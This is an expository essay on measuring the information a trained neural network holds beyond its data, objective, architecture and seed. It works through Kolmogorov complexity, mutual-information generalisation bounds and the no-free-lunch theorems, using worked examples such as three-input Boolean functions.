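# How much information a trained model contains beyond its data, objective and architecture

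## What goes into a trained model, and how information is counted

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a neural network uses to turn an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through layers of multiplications and additions. A large language model has billions of weights. A training program computes them from example data, a score to improve, a layout for the network and a few settings. Researchers disagree about how much of the structure in the finished file was already present in what the training program was given, and about whether anyone can measure the difference.

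Standard measures from information theory give odd results when used to count the information in a trained model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that trains on games against itself, without human games. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm take little space to write down, yet the resulting network is large and plays at a superhuman level. The classical theories seem to imply that this network has learned next to nothing, which Finzi and colleagues consider plainly wrong.

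### Training as a program

In outline, a training run has the form

weights = Train(data, objective, architecture, seed, number of steps).

The program first uses the seed, a number that starts a random number generator, to draw random starting weights. It then runs the network on a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that rises as the outputs get worse. It uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves each one slightly in that direction. The update is wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇L(wₖ), where wₖ stands for the weights after k steps, L for the loss on the batch, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. The program repeats this for a set number of steps and saves the final weights. The update rule is, strictly speaking, one more input, though usually a short one. Two runs with identical inputs produce identical files if the hardware does its arithmetic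 in the same order both times.

The data are normally the largest input and the only one that records facts about the task. Their size in bits can still be small compared with the model. The labels for 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with ten possible digits for each image, contain at most 60,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 200,000 bits (25 kilobytes). A modest network of a million weights at 32 bits each takes up 160 times as much space.

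The objective determines which outputs count as mistakes and how bad each mistake is. It may be one line of code, but the same photographs produce quite different models depending on whether the objective rewards naming the object in them or filling in missing pixels. The architecture, meaning the layout of the layers, limits which functions the network can compute. It also makes some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others, and a random or nearly random search will find those functions first. This is one source of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data.

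A seed is short, but the program expands it into millions or billions of random-looking starting values and an order for the batches. Much of this randomness remains after training. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) says that compressing the weights directly works poorly because the file still contains random information from the initialisation and the training procedure that is irrelevant to the task. Specifying a run length of a million steps takes only about 20 bits, but those steps require an enormous amount of computing, and people disagree about whether computing counts as a contribution in its own right.

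### Bits relative to what

The number of bits in a file of trained weights depends on what the receiver already has. Suppose Alice has trained the digit classifier and wants Bob to have it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets up a transfer of this kind. Alice and Bob share the architecture, the starting weights, the update rule with its settings, and the images without their labels. Alice sends only the labels, and Bob runs the training program to get exactly her weights, so 200,000 bits are enough for a network of any size. If Bob already had the labels, Alice would have nothing left to send. If he had only a bare computer, she would have to send the images and the training code as well as the labels, or else the weights themselves.

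Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) point out in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* that standard measures based on probability can also become degenerate once training ends, because the weights are then fixed and the network is a deterministic map. Entropy is zero when an outcome is certain. Yang and colleagues note that the mutual information between the training data and the weights can be infinite when the training procedure is deterministic.

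So someone has to choose a reference distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible results and so determines how common or rare the actual result is. Achille and colleagues call their own choice arbitrary and compare it to choosing a unit of measurement. The comparison is imperfect, because a new reference distribution can change which of two models contains more information, whereas going from metres to feet rescales every length by the same factor.

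### The measures

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome drawn from a known probability distribution. The formula is H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)), summed over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely symbols has 3. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the messages, not their content, so a source that sends one of two encyclopaedias has an entropy of at most 1 bit. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) observe in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that this limit holds for any source with only two possible messages, however complicated they are.

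Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one random quantity, X, reduces uncertainty about another, Y: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the entropy of Y and H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains once X is known. For example, the roll of a fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Learning whether the roll is even or odd leaves three equally likely possibilities, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The mutual information between the roll and its parity is therefore 1 bit.

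Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected number of extra bits needed per sample to code samples from one distribution with a code built for another. It is KL(Q‖P) = Σ q(x) log₂ (q(x)/p(x)), where Q is the actual source and P is the distribution the code was built for. A code built for eight equally likely symbols uses 3 bits per symbol. If the source produces only two of the eight, equally often, 1 bit would be enough, so the divergence is 2 bits. Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite, because a code built for only those two symbols cannot encode the other six. Achille and colleagues apply this measure to weights, with P a distribution chosen before seeing the data and Q one chosen afterwards.

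The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts, with no limit on running time. The definition doesn't use probabilities. A million zeros have a tiny K because a short program can print them; specifying the length of the string takes about 30 bits in the code that Grünwald and Vitányi use, and the rest of the program is a fixed overhead. The first million binary digits of π look random, but their K is the same up to a constant. The choice of programming language shifts every K by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator attached. A serious drawback is that no algorithm can compute K in general, and a compressed file gives only an upper bound.

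Conditional complexity, written K(x|y), is the number of bits in the shortest program that turns y into x. Suppose y is a record of a million coin flips and x is the same record with heads and tails swapped. On its own, x almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, but a program of a few dozen characters can produce it from y.

A two-part description encodes a model first, then the data using that model. Its length is L(M) + log₂ (1/P(x|M)), where L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model M and P(x|M) is the probability that M assigns to the data x. The preferred model is the one that minimizes this total. If 900 of 1,000 coin flips came up heads, writing the flips out directly takes 1,000 bits. Describing the model "heads nine times in ten" takes about 10 bits, and a code built for that bias then needs about 469 bits for the sequence, for a total of about 479. A more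 elaborate model shortens the description only if it saves more bits in the second part than it adds to the first.

### Large files with little in them, and long strings with nothing to learn

A billion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 billion bits of storage, but that figure is a poor guide to how much information training put in them. Achille and colleagues suggest disturbing a weight and checking whether the loss changes. If it doesn't, the weight's exact value held no information about the task, and a coarser or random value would have worked as well. Engineers use this when they round weights to save memory. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best rounding methods use 4 bits per weight or fewer with a minor loss in performance.

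Rounding still uses bits for every weight, however little the network has learned. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a model with billions of weights trained on only a few data points. The seed, the training program and those few points reproduce the model exactly, so it has a short description, but its weights typically aren't mostly zeros or built from a few repeated patterns. Qiu and colleagues propose a code that describes the training process instead of the weights. For language models with a well-balanced ratio of size to data, this code takes roughly 1 bit per weight. That figure is for a close stand-in for the original model, which the code rebuilds from a shared starting point and a series of short messages. It is also an upper bound, so the true information content may be smaller.

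Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, reach a similar conclusion by counting. If K of N possible weight settings fit the training data, then picking out a fitting one takes log₂ N − log₂ K bits, since it does not matter which of the K it is. To describe a fitting setting this briefly, they draw random settings from a seeded generator until one fits, then record only the seed and the number of draws. If one setting in a million fits, the number of draws takes about 20 bits to write down, and no more than 30 with a probability above 99.9 per cent. The calculation does not involve the number of weights, so a huge file can have a very short description. The method is impractical for training networks because each extra bit doubles the expected search. It also describes typical solutions, and the solutions that real training finds may not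 be typical.

Random strings, by contrast, have high Kolmogorov complexity but contain nothing to learn. A million fair coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits; by the counting argument in Grünwald and Vitányi, fewer than one string in a thousand has a description ten bits shorter than itself. Yet studying the first half of the flips doesn't help anyone predict the second half. In a two-part description, the model is just "a fair coin", which takes a few bits, and everything else counts as data. Finzi and colleagues give the example of animal photographs with randomly shuffled pixels, which have high entropy but no useful features for a network to learn. A count of bits alone therefore doesn't distinguish regularities that help on new cases from accidents.

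### Three inputs, eight rows

For example, a Boolean function of three inputs takes three binary digits and returns one. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 input rows, and a function gives each row a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions. Specifying one of them takes 8 bits, one for each row.

In the lecture slides *Is Learning Feasible?*, Chan (2020) labels six of the rows and asks what labels the other two should have.

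| Input | Label | Exactly one 1 | Odd number of 1s | Third candidate | Fourth candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | ? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | ? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Six labels supply 6 bits and rule out 252 of the 256 functions, leaving four that fit all six. One returns 1 when exactly one input is 1, another returns 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and the other two have no simple description. Choosing among the four takes 2 more bits, which must come from something other than the labels. The architecture might make one candidate far more common than the rest among the possible weight settings. Or the seed might determine the choice, which would then be a guess with a one in four chance of being right.

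The figures 8, 6 and 2 assume a reference distribution in which all 256 functions are equally likely. Suppose instead that the reference gives the odd-number rule a probability of one half and splits the other half equally among the remaining 255 functions. Before any labels, naming the odd-number rule takes 1 bit and naming any other function takes about 9. After the same six labels, the odd-number rule has a probability of nearly 99 per cent, and naming it takes about 0.02 bits. If the right answer is instead "exactly one 1", naming it takes 8 bits, compared with 2 when all functions start out equally likely.

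The same set-up works at larger sizes. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ rows and 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions, so seven inputs give 128 rows and about 3 × 10³⁸ functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses Boolean functions as a model system, training networks on some of the rows and testing them on the rest. Boolean functions are useful here because the experimenter can choose how complicated the target function is and calculate how probable each function was before and after training.

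### Five views

On one view, training adds no information, because the weights are a function of the inputs and processing cannot increase the information those inputs hold about the task. On a second, success on unseen cases must come from prior assumptions, because the data alone leave those cases open. On a third, optimisation adds information, measured by how rare a result as good as the one found would be under a reference distribution. On a fourth, based on compression, the information in a model is the length of its shortest description, whatever the size of the file. Finzi and colleagues defend a fifth view, that computation creates information for observers with limited computing power. They call the amount epiplexity and define it as the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed computing budget.

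## The view that training adds nothing to its inputs

A training program gets all its facts about a task from its inputs. If the data leave a question about the task open, computing on the data can't answer it, except by luck or because someone built the answer into the program. Training can still make the information in the data easier to use. Suppose someone wants to estimate how biased a coin is from 1,000 flips. Grünwald and Vitányi show that only the number of heads matters, because the order of the flips has no bearing on the bias. The count fits in 10 bits and is much easier to use than the full record, but it contains no more information about the bias. On this view, a trained network is the same kind of summary on a far larger scale.

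### Task, data and weights

Let T be the task, drawn from some range of possible tasks, D the training data and W the weights. The data processing inequality states that

I(T;W) ≤ I(T;D).

The weights cannot contain more information about the task than the data did. The proof expands the information that D and W together contain about T in two ways:

I(T;D) + I(T;W|D) = I(T;W) + I(T;D|W).

The term I(T;W|D) is the information the weights give about the task to someone who already has the data. It is zero if the designers chose the code and the seed independently of the task. The last term is the information the data give about the task beyond what the weights give. It can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

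If all 256 three-input functions are again equally likely and six of the eight labels are given, the data contain 6 bits about the task. A network that reproduces those six labels and fills in the other two by a fixed rule also contains 6 bits about the task. Averaged over the 256 tasks, it gets all eight labels right a quarter of the time, the same rate as random guessing on the other two.

Suppose the designer has seen all eight labels and writes code that fills in the last two correctly. The weights then contain 8 bits about the task, the 6 in the data plus 2 that the designer put into the code. The inequality holds only if we count the code C as an input, which gives I(T;W) ≤ I(T;D,C).

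In practice, designers always know something about the task. They choose an architecture that suits photographs when they know the inputs will be photographs, and they often start from weights already trained on related data. If a team trains 1,000 versions of a network and keeps the one that scores best on held-out examples, that choice alone can bring in up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information from those examples.

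Such knowledge can also be included in the distribution of tasks. If the odd-number rule has a probability of one half and the other 255 functions share the rest, the task starts with an entropy of only about 5 bits instead of 8. Whether the designer has added information or merely started with less uncertainty depends on the reference distribution. The inequality holds in both cases, but it does not determine how much of the information to attribute to each source.

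The inequality also describes averages over tasks. With one fixed task, T has zero entropy and both sides are zero, so the inequality can't measure how much information a particular model contains about a particular task. Measuring that requires Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to individual objects.

### A single training run

For any computable function f and any input x, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where c is a constant that does not depend on x or f. The shortest program for x, the shortest program for f, and a few instructions that pass x to f together form a program for f(x). The shortest program for f(x) can be no longer than this one.

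Training is a function of this kind. Given the data, the code, the seed and the number of steps, a very short program produces the weights: run this code on these inputs for this many steps, then print the result. So

K(W | data, code, seed, steps) ≤ c,

and c is the same for a network of a thousand weights and one of a trillion. Someone who has none of the inputs needs at most K(data) + K(code) + K(seed) + K(steps) + c bits. Training for a million steps instead of a thousand raises this limit by only about 10 bits, the extra length of the number, even if the two sets of weights have little in common. The same reasoning leads to the odd conclusion that AlphaZero learned next to nothing.

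These formulas count every bit of the weights, including leftover noise from the seed. To count only the bits that concern the task, one needs a version of mutual information for individual objects. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a reissue of a paper from 1984, uses

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

which is roughly the number of bits saved by describing x and y together instead of separately. Levin proves that processing x cannot increase this quantity by more than a constant, and remarks that "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" Grünwald and Vitányi give a version in which the allowance is explicit. If x is the training data and y is a complete table of correct answers, it becomes

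I(weights : answers) ≤ I(data : answers) + K(training program) + c.

Here K(training program) is the length of the shortest program, including its seed and step count, that produces the weights from the data. This term also includes any knowledge the designers wrote into the code, so there is no need to assume that they knew nothing about the task.

A randomly drawn seed could also be good by luck. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the probability of gaining d bits through random processing is at most a constant times 2⁻ᵈ. In the three-input example, a network that guesses the two missing labels at random has a one in four chance of gaining 2 bits. The chance of gaining 20 bits this way is about one in a million, up to the constant.

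These results apply only to programs that halt. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, gives a counterexample for programs that run forever. The program reads a number n, runs every program of up to n bits in parallel, and prints each result as it appears. If n is a million, the input takes about 20 bits to describe, but the printout eventually includes every string with a complexity of up to a million bits, so its own complexity is at least about a million bits. Nobody can tell, however, when the last result has appeared. A training run with a set number of steps halts, so the counterexample does not apply to it.

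### How much a learning program can supply

English's *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* considers a program that learns a target function, written as a string x that lists all the function's values. The program guesses each value before reading it, and chooses where to look next based on what it has read so far. The values, in the order the program reads them, form a second string, y. Anyone with the program can convert x to y by running it, or y to x by trying every possible x until the program produces y, so the complexities of x and y differ by at most the complexity of the program, plus a constant. A program that guessed every value correctly would amount to a compressed copy of the function, so it would have to be at least as complex as the function.

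Suppose a function of 30 binary inputs has a random bit as its output for each input. Its table has 2³⁰ rows, or about 1.07 billion. Suppose also that the learning program is a million bytes long, or 8 million bits. The program and a list of its mistakes are enough to reconstruct the table, so the list must contain at least 1.066 billion bits. It can need that many only if the program is wrong on at least about 45 per cent of the rows, which is at most about 5 percentage points better than a coin toss. To be right on every row, the program would have to be about 134 megabytes long.

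English's argument covers deterministic programs, including those with a fixed seed. It limits the number of bits a program supplies, which is a poor guide to how useful those bits are. If the target is "an odd number of 1s" instead of a random table, a program of a few dozen characters can get all the rows right without seeing any data. The training code for a large model is tiny compared with its data, so by count of bits, nearly everything in the model came from the data. But a few hundred bits of code can settle a billion cases that the data leave open, so the code's short length is weak evidence that the designers contributed little.

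### Learners that know almost nothing

Could a learner do well with no knowledge of the task at all? In theory, yes, if it has unlimited time. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is its length in bits. It then predicts by weighted vote. A related distribution in Grünwald and Vitányi shows why this works. They define m(x) = 2^(−K(x)) and cite a theorem that, for every computable distribution f,

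log₂ (1/m(x)) ≤ log₂ (1/f(x)) + K(f) + c.

Coding the data with m therefore takes at most K(f) + c more bits than coding it with the true distribution f, however long the data are. For a coin that comes up heads nine times in ten, this bound is about 10 bits plus a constant, whether there are a thousand flips or a billion. This holds even though m is defined without reference to coins, only by giving more weight to shorter programs.

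Unfortunately, nobody can run it, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever halt.

Levin search avoids this problem by limiting how long each program can run. It applies to problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as finding the prime factors of a number. The search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of l bits a share of the time proportional to 2⁻ˡ. Levin shows that a search of this kind is the fastest possible for any such problem, up to a constant factor, but the constant is enormous. If a program of l bits finds the solution in t steps, the search takes about 2ˡ × t steps. For a program of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters, a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need around 40,000 years, even if the program finished in one step.

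Neither learner contains much besides a general preference for short programs (and, in Levin's case, fast ones). Both compensate for their lack of task knowledge with long computation, and Kolmogorov complexity does not count computation time. For example, the product of two large primes determines its factors, so the factors have roughly constant complexity given the product, and a search that takes centuries to find them adds no information. People who define information relative to limited computing power consider this reason enough to reject the measure.

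### A limit on overfitting

The view has at least one useful consequence for ordinary machine learning. A network usually does better on its training examples than on new ones, and the difference is its generalisation gap. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove that

|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(D;W) / n),

where n is the number of independent training examples, I(D;W) is the mutual information between the data and the weights, and σ limits how widely the loss on one example can vary. (Formally, the loss is σ-subgaussian.) If the loss is always between 0 and 1, σ can be ½, and the limit becomes √(I(D;W) / 2n). The formula uses natural logarithms, so one bit counts as 0.693.

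The proof compares the actual situation with an imaginary one in which the weights have no connection to the data used to score them. In the imaginary situation there is no gap on average, and I(D;W) is the KL divergence between the two situations. A standard inequality for KL divergence then gives, for every number λ,

λ × gap − λ²σ²/2n ≤ I(D;W).

Setting λ to n × gap/σ² turns this into n × gap²/2σ² ≤ I(D;W), which rearranges to the result.

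For example, suppose a network trains on 60,000 images of digits and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the weights contain 1,000 bits about the training set, the gap is at most 7.6 percentage points on average. With 10,000 bits, the limit is 24 points. With 200,000 bits, enough to store every label, the limit exceeds 100 points and so doesn't restrict the gap at all.

Information is a bad thing here because I(D;W) measures how much the weights depend on which examples happened to be in the training set. Xu and Raginsky hold fixed the distribution that the examples come from, and with it the task, so nothing else about the training set varies. A network could have learned a great deal about the task and still have a low I(D;W).

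The designers' knowledge turns up again here. Xu and Raginsky analyse the Gibbs algorithm, which picks weights w at random with a probability proportional to Q(w)e^(−βL(w)). L is the training loss, β controls how closely the algorithm follows the data, and Q is a distribution chosen in advance. For losses between 0 and 1 and a countable set of candidates, the expected loss on new examples exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

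(1/β) ln (1/Q(best)) + β/2n.

With 10,000 examples and a million candidates, all equally likely under Q, the best choice of β brings this down to about 5 percentage points. Xu and Raginsky also consider a designer who ranks the candidates and gives the i-th a probability of 6/(π²i²). If the best candidate is ranked first, the excess is at most about 1 point, so a better initial guess can substitute for more data.

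### Where the measurement breaks down

Calculating I(D;W), the mutual information between the data and the weights, often fails for real networks trained in the ordinary way. If the data and weights are real numbers and training is deterministic, the mutual information can be infinite.

A model with a single weight is enough to show this. Suppose the data are 100 measurements from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the weight is their average. The average varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the data determine it exactly, to infinitely many decimal places, so the weight contains infinitely many bits of information about the data. Xu and Raginsky's limit on the gap is therefore infinite too, even though averaging 100 numbers carries little risk of overfitting.

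A random seed does not solve the problem, because for given data a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different results, and narrowing a continuous range to a finite list still takes infinitely many bits. *Chaining Mutual Information and Tightening Generalization Bounds* (2018) notes that the bound also becomes infinite for training methods that add "degenerate" noise at every step (roughly, noise that does not affect some directions).

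The usual remedy is to blur the weights. Xu and Raginsky suggest rounding them or adding noise after training, and by the data processing inequality this can only lower the mutual information. In the example of the average, adding bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of τ gives

I = ½ log₂ (1 + 0.01/τ²) bits.

With τ = 0.1 the model contains half a bit about its data. With τ = 0.001 it contains 6.6 bits, and with τ = 0.000001 it contains 16.6. Every tenfold reduction in the noise adds about 3.3 bits, without limit. The data and training procedure are the same in each case, so there is no reason to treat any one of these figures as the information in the model. Rounding has the same drawback, because the answer depends on how coarse the rounding is. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) describes binning, which groups nearby values, as a way to handle infinite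 mutual information, and argues that researchers who report finite figures for deterministic networks already do something similar implicitly.

Computers store weights with a limited number of digits, so the information in them is always finite, but it can still be too large to give a useful limit on the gap between training and test loss. A million weights at 32 bits each can contain up to 32 million bits. With 60,000 training images, the limit on the gap could then be as high as 13.6, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1.

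Noise is less artificial when it is part of the training method. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) reports that bounds of this family give meaningful guarantees for modern networks trained with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to every update. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which has no added noise, the guarantees require a surrogate. The same work reports that even for some simple classes of models that are known to generalise, the mutual information bound provably cannot show that they do.

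Other researchers measure different quantities. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) uses the information between the output and one training example at a time. In the example of the average, this gives a sensible figure of about 0.007 bits for each measurement, without any added noise. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) points out that weights may contain information about the training set that the network never uses to make predictions, and measures the information in the predictions instead.

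*Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) instead measures how easily someone could tell a model's training examples from unused ones. Imagine 60,000 pairs of images, with a coin toss for each pair deciding which image goes into the training set. Conditional mutual information is the number of bits that someone who can see all the pairs could learn about the tosses from the weights. It can't exceed 60,000 bits, however precise the weights are. But it doesn't measure how much the network has learned about digits, and a network that recognises them perfectly could score close to zero.

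## The view that success on a task must come from prior assumptions

On this view, a network that gets the two open rows of the three-input table right more often than a coin toss would does so either because somebody built suitable assumptions into the training program or by luck. The main support comes from two results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert proved one in 1996 for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), and he and William Macready proved the other in 1997 for search.

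### The theorem for learning

A learner is any rule that takes labelled examples from a finite set of inputs and guesses the label of every other input from a finite set of labels. Its score is its error on inputs outside the training set, averaged equally over every possible way of labelling the inputs. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a version of the no-free-lunch theorem in which each input has one correct label. If there are k possible labels, every learner has an average error of (k − 1)/k, the same as random guessing, which is 50 per cent for two labels and 90 per cent for ten. Wolpert's own version also covers labels that are partly random.

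Listing the cases proves this for the three-input example. The four functions that fit the six known labels give the rows 110 and 111 the labels 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. Any learner's answer for these two rows must also be one of these four pairs. The table shows how many of the two labels are correct in each case.

| Correct labels | Learner answers 0, 0 | Learner answers 0, 1 | Learner answers 1, 0 | Learner answers 1, 1 |
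|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every column adds up to 4 correct labels out of 8, so every learner averages 50 per cent. A learner that picks its answer at random gets an average of the columns, which is also 50 per cent. The same table applies to each of the 64 ways of labelling the first six rows, so the result holds over all 256 functions.

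The restriction to unseen inputs matters because a learner scored on all eight rows averages 7 correct if it memorises its six examples and 4 if it ignores them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that most of learning theory scores learners on all inputs. They describe a textbook theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David that uses this kind of scoring and doesn't average over labellings. If a learner sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is some labelling on which its expected error is at least a quarter, although another learner gets that labelling entirely right. The quarter comes from an average error of 50 per cent on the unseen half. The other learner can be one that always outputs that labelling, whatever the data.

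### The theorem for search

A search method tries candidates one at a time to find one with a good score, and it learns each candidate's score only by trying it. Wolpert and Macready considered all functions from a finite set of candidates to a finite set of scores. If every function counts equally, any two methods that never repeat a candidate produce each possible sequence of scores equally often. Wolpert notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the ban on repeats corresponds to scoring a learner only on unseen inputs.

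The theorem can hold for a set that doesn't include every possible function. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods have the same average performance over a finite set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if, for each function in it, it also contains every function made by reshuffling that function's scores among the candidates. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains why closure under permutation is enough. Even someone who knows which scores remain knows nothing about where they are, because every arrangement of them among the untried candidates is equally likely.

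Suppose a prize is in one of four boxes. The set of four possible functions is closed under permutation, and every order of opening the boxes finds the prize after 2.5 openings on average. If the prize can only be in box 1 or box 2, the set is no longer closed. Opening those two first then takes 1.5 openings on average, and leaving them until last takes 3.5. Closure under permutation is enough for the search theorem but not for the learning theorem, because in the four-box case anyone who has opened three empty boxes can predict that the prize is in the fourth.

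Very few sets of functions meet the condition. For functions with three binary inputs and one binary output, reshuffling the outputs preserves the number of 1s, which can be anything from zero to eight. A closed set must contain all the functions with a given number of 1s or none of them. So only 2⁹ = 512 of the 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible sets are closed, counting the empty set. Igel and Toussaint report that the fraction of sets that are closed is negligible in general. But this count is weak evidence about real problems because it gives every set of functions equal weight, much as the theorem gives every function equal weight.

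A better argument, made by Igel and Toussaint in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, is that the classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation. For instance, swapping two neighbouring stops on a delivery route usually changes its length only a little, and randomly reshuffling the lengths among routes would destroy that pattern. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that no-free-lunch theorems do not hold for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. Still, if a class is not closed, it follows only that some methods do better than others, perhaps by very little.

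### Versatile or quick to train

Denker, Wittner and Cooper (1987), in *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, argued that a network can't both be able to implement every function and learn from a small number of examples. They imagine a huge collection of copies of one network, each with different weights, and treat training as discarding the copies that disagree with the examples. Each example eliminates at most half of the remaining functions on average, so narrowing all 2 to the power 2ᴺ functions of N binary inputs down to one takes about 2ᴺ examples, which is every possible example (1,048,576 for 20 inputs).

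If the architecture can implement only 2ˢ functions, about s examples are enough. A 20-input network limited to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions would need around 1,000 examples, or less than 0.1 per cent of the table. The number s can't exceed the number of bits in the weights and is usually smaller, because many weight settings compute the same function. In a layer of 10 hidden units (units between the input and the output), reordering the units or flipping their signs gives 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings, which takes about 32 bits off the total. Denker and colleagues advise engineers not to make a network more general than necessary.

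Their argument considers the number of functions but not how common each one is among the copies. Suppose, as before, that the odd-number rule has a probability of one half and the other 255 functions share the rest. This network can implement every function of three inputs, but if the odd-number rule is correct, six labels make it almost certain. So a versatile network can learn some functions quickly.

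No learner can quickly learn most Boolean functions. With seven inputs, the truth table has 128 rows, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. A deterministic learner that always sees the same 64 rows can receive 2⁶⁴ different sets of labels, so it can return at most 2⁶⁴ different functions. It therefore gets at most one function in 2⁶⁴, or about one in 18 billion billion, completely right.

### Random labels contain no pattern

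Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, accept the theorem's mathematics but object to its averaging over all possible labellings. Almost all labellings are incompressible, like almost all records of coin flips. For a million random yes-or-no labels, the chance that any program shortens them by even 1,000 bits, or 0.1 per cent, is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰. The average is therefore almost entirely over noise, which has no pattern to learn.

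Goldblum and colleagues then connect compression to accuracy. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability p(y|x) to each possible label y for an input x. Its cross-entropy, CE, is the average of ln (1/p(y|x)) over the correct labels, and is low when the classifier gives those labels high probabilities. For a receiver who already has the inputs and the classifier, a method called arithmetic coding can write n labels in at most n × CE/ln 2 + 2 bits. Otherwise the sender must also describe the classifier, which takes K(p) bits, plus about 2 log₂ K(p) bits so that the receiver can separate the two parts of the message. Dividing by n gives

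K(labels | inputs)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c)/n.

If a classifier for the 60,000 digit images has a cross-entropy of 0.05 nats per label and someone can compress it to 50,000 bits, the labels take about 4,300 bits given the classifier. The whole message then takes about 54,400 bits plus a constant, a little over a quarter of the original 200,000. A classifier of a million uncompressed 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, so the inequality would not be useful for 60,000 labels. But the sender only has to describe the classifier once, so with enough examples any classifier that does better than chance compresses the labels.

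Their Theorem 3.1 runs this in reverse. With C classes there are Cⁿ labellings, and fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ of them have programs of k bits or less. So, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, labels drawn uniformly at random have a complexity above n log₂ C − log₂ (1/δ) − 3 bits. Putting this into the inequality and solving for the cross-entropy gives, for every classifier at once,

CE ≥ ln C − (ln 2/n)(K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂ (1/δ) + c).

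The first term, ln C, is the cross-entropy of a classifier that gives every label the same probability. With ten classes it is about 2.30. For a classifier of 50,000 bits and 60,000 random labels, with δ = 0.001, the cross-entropy must be at least 1.72, ignoring the constant. With 6 million labels, this minimum rises to nearly 2.30. A classifier can reach zero cross-entropy only if its description is about as long as the labels, which amounts to storing them.

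Theorem 3.1 concerns how well a model can fit a given set of labels, including those it trained on, whereas Wolpert's theorem concerns labels the learner has not seen. A large network can fit random labels by memorising them, which Theorem 3.1 allows, but it will do no better than chance on new random labels.

Real data look quite different from random data. Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary compression program to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the program needed to decompress it, but only to 836.7 megabytes when they shuffled the data first. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 gigabytes when shuffled. Much of the saving therefore came from the order of the data, not just from more efficient storage. They also used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections. They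 conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of inductive bias, though they concede that nobody can prove mathematically what real datasets are like.

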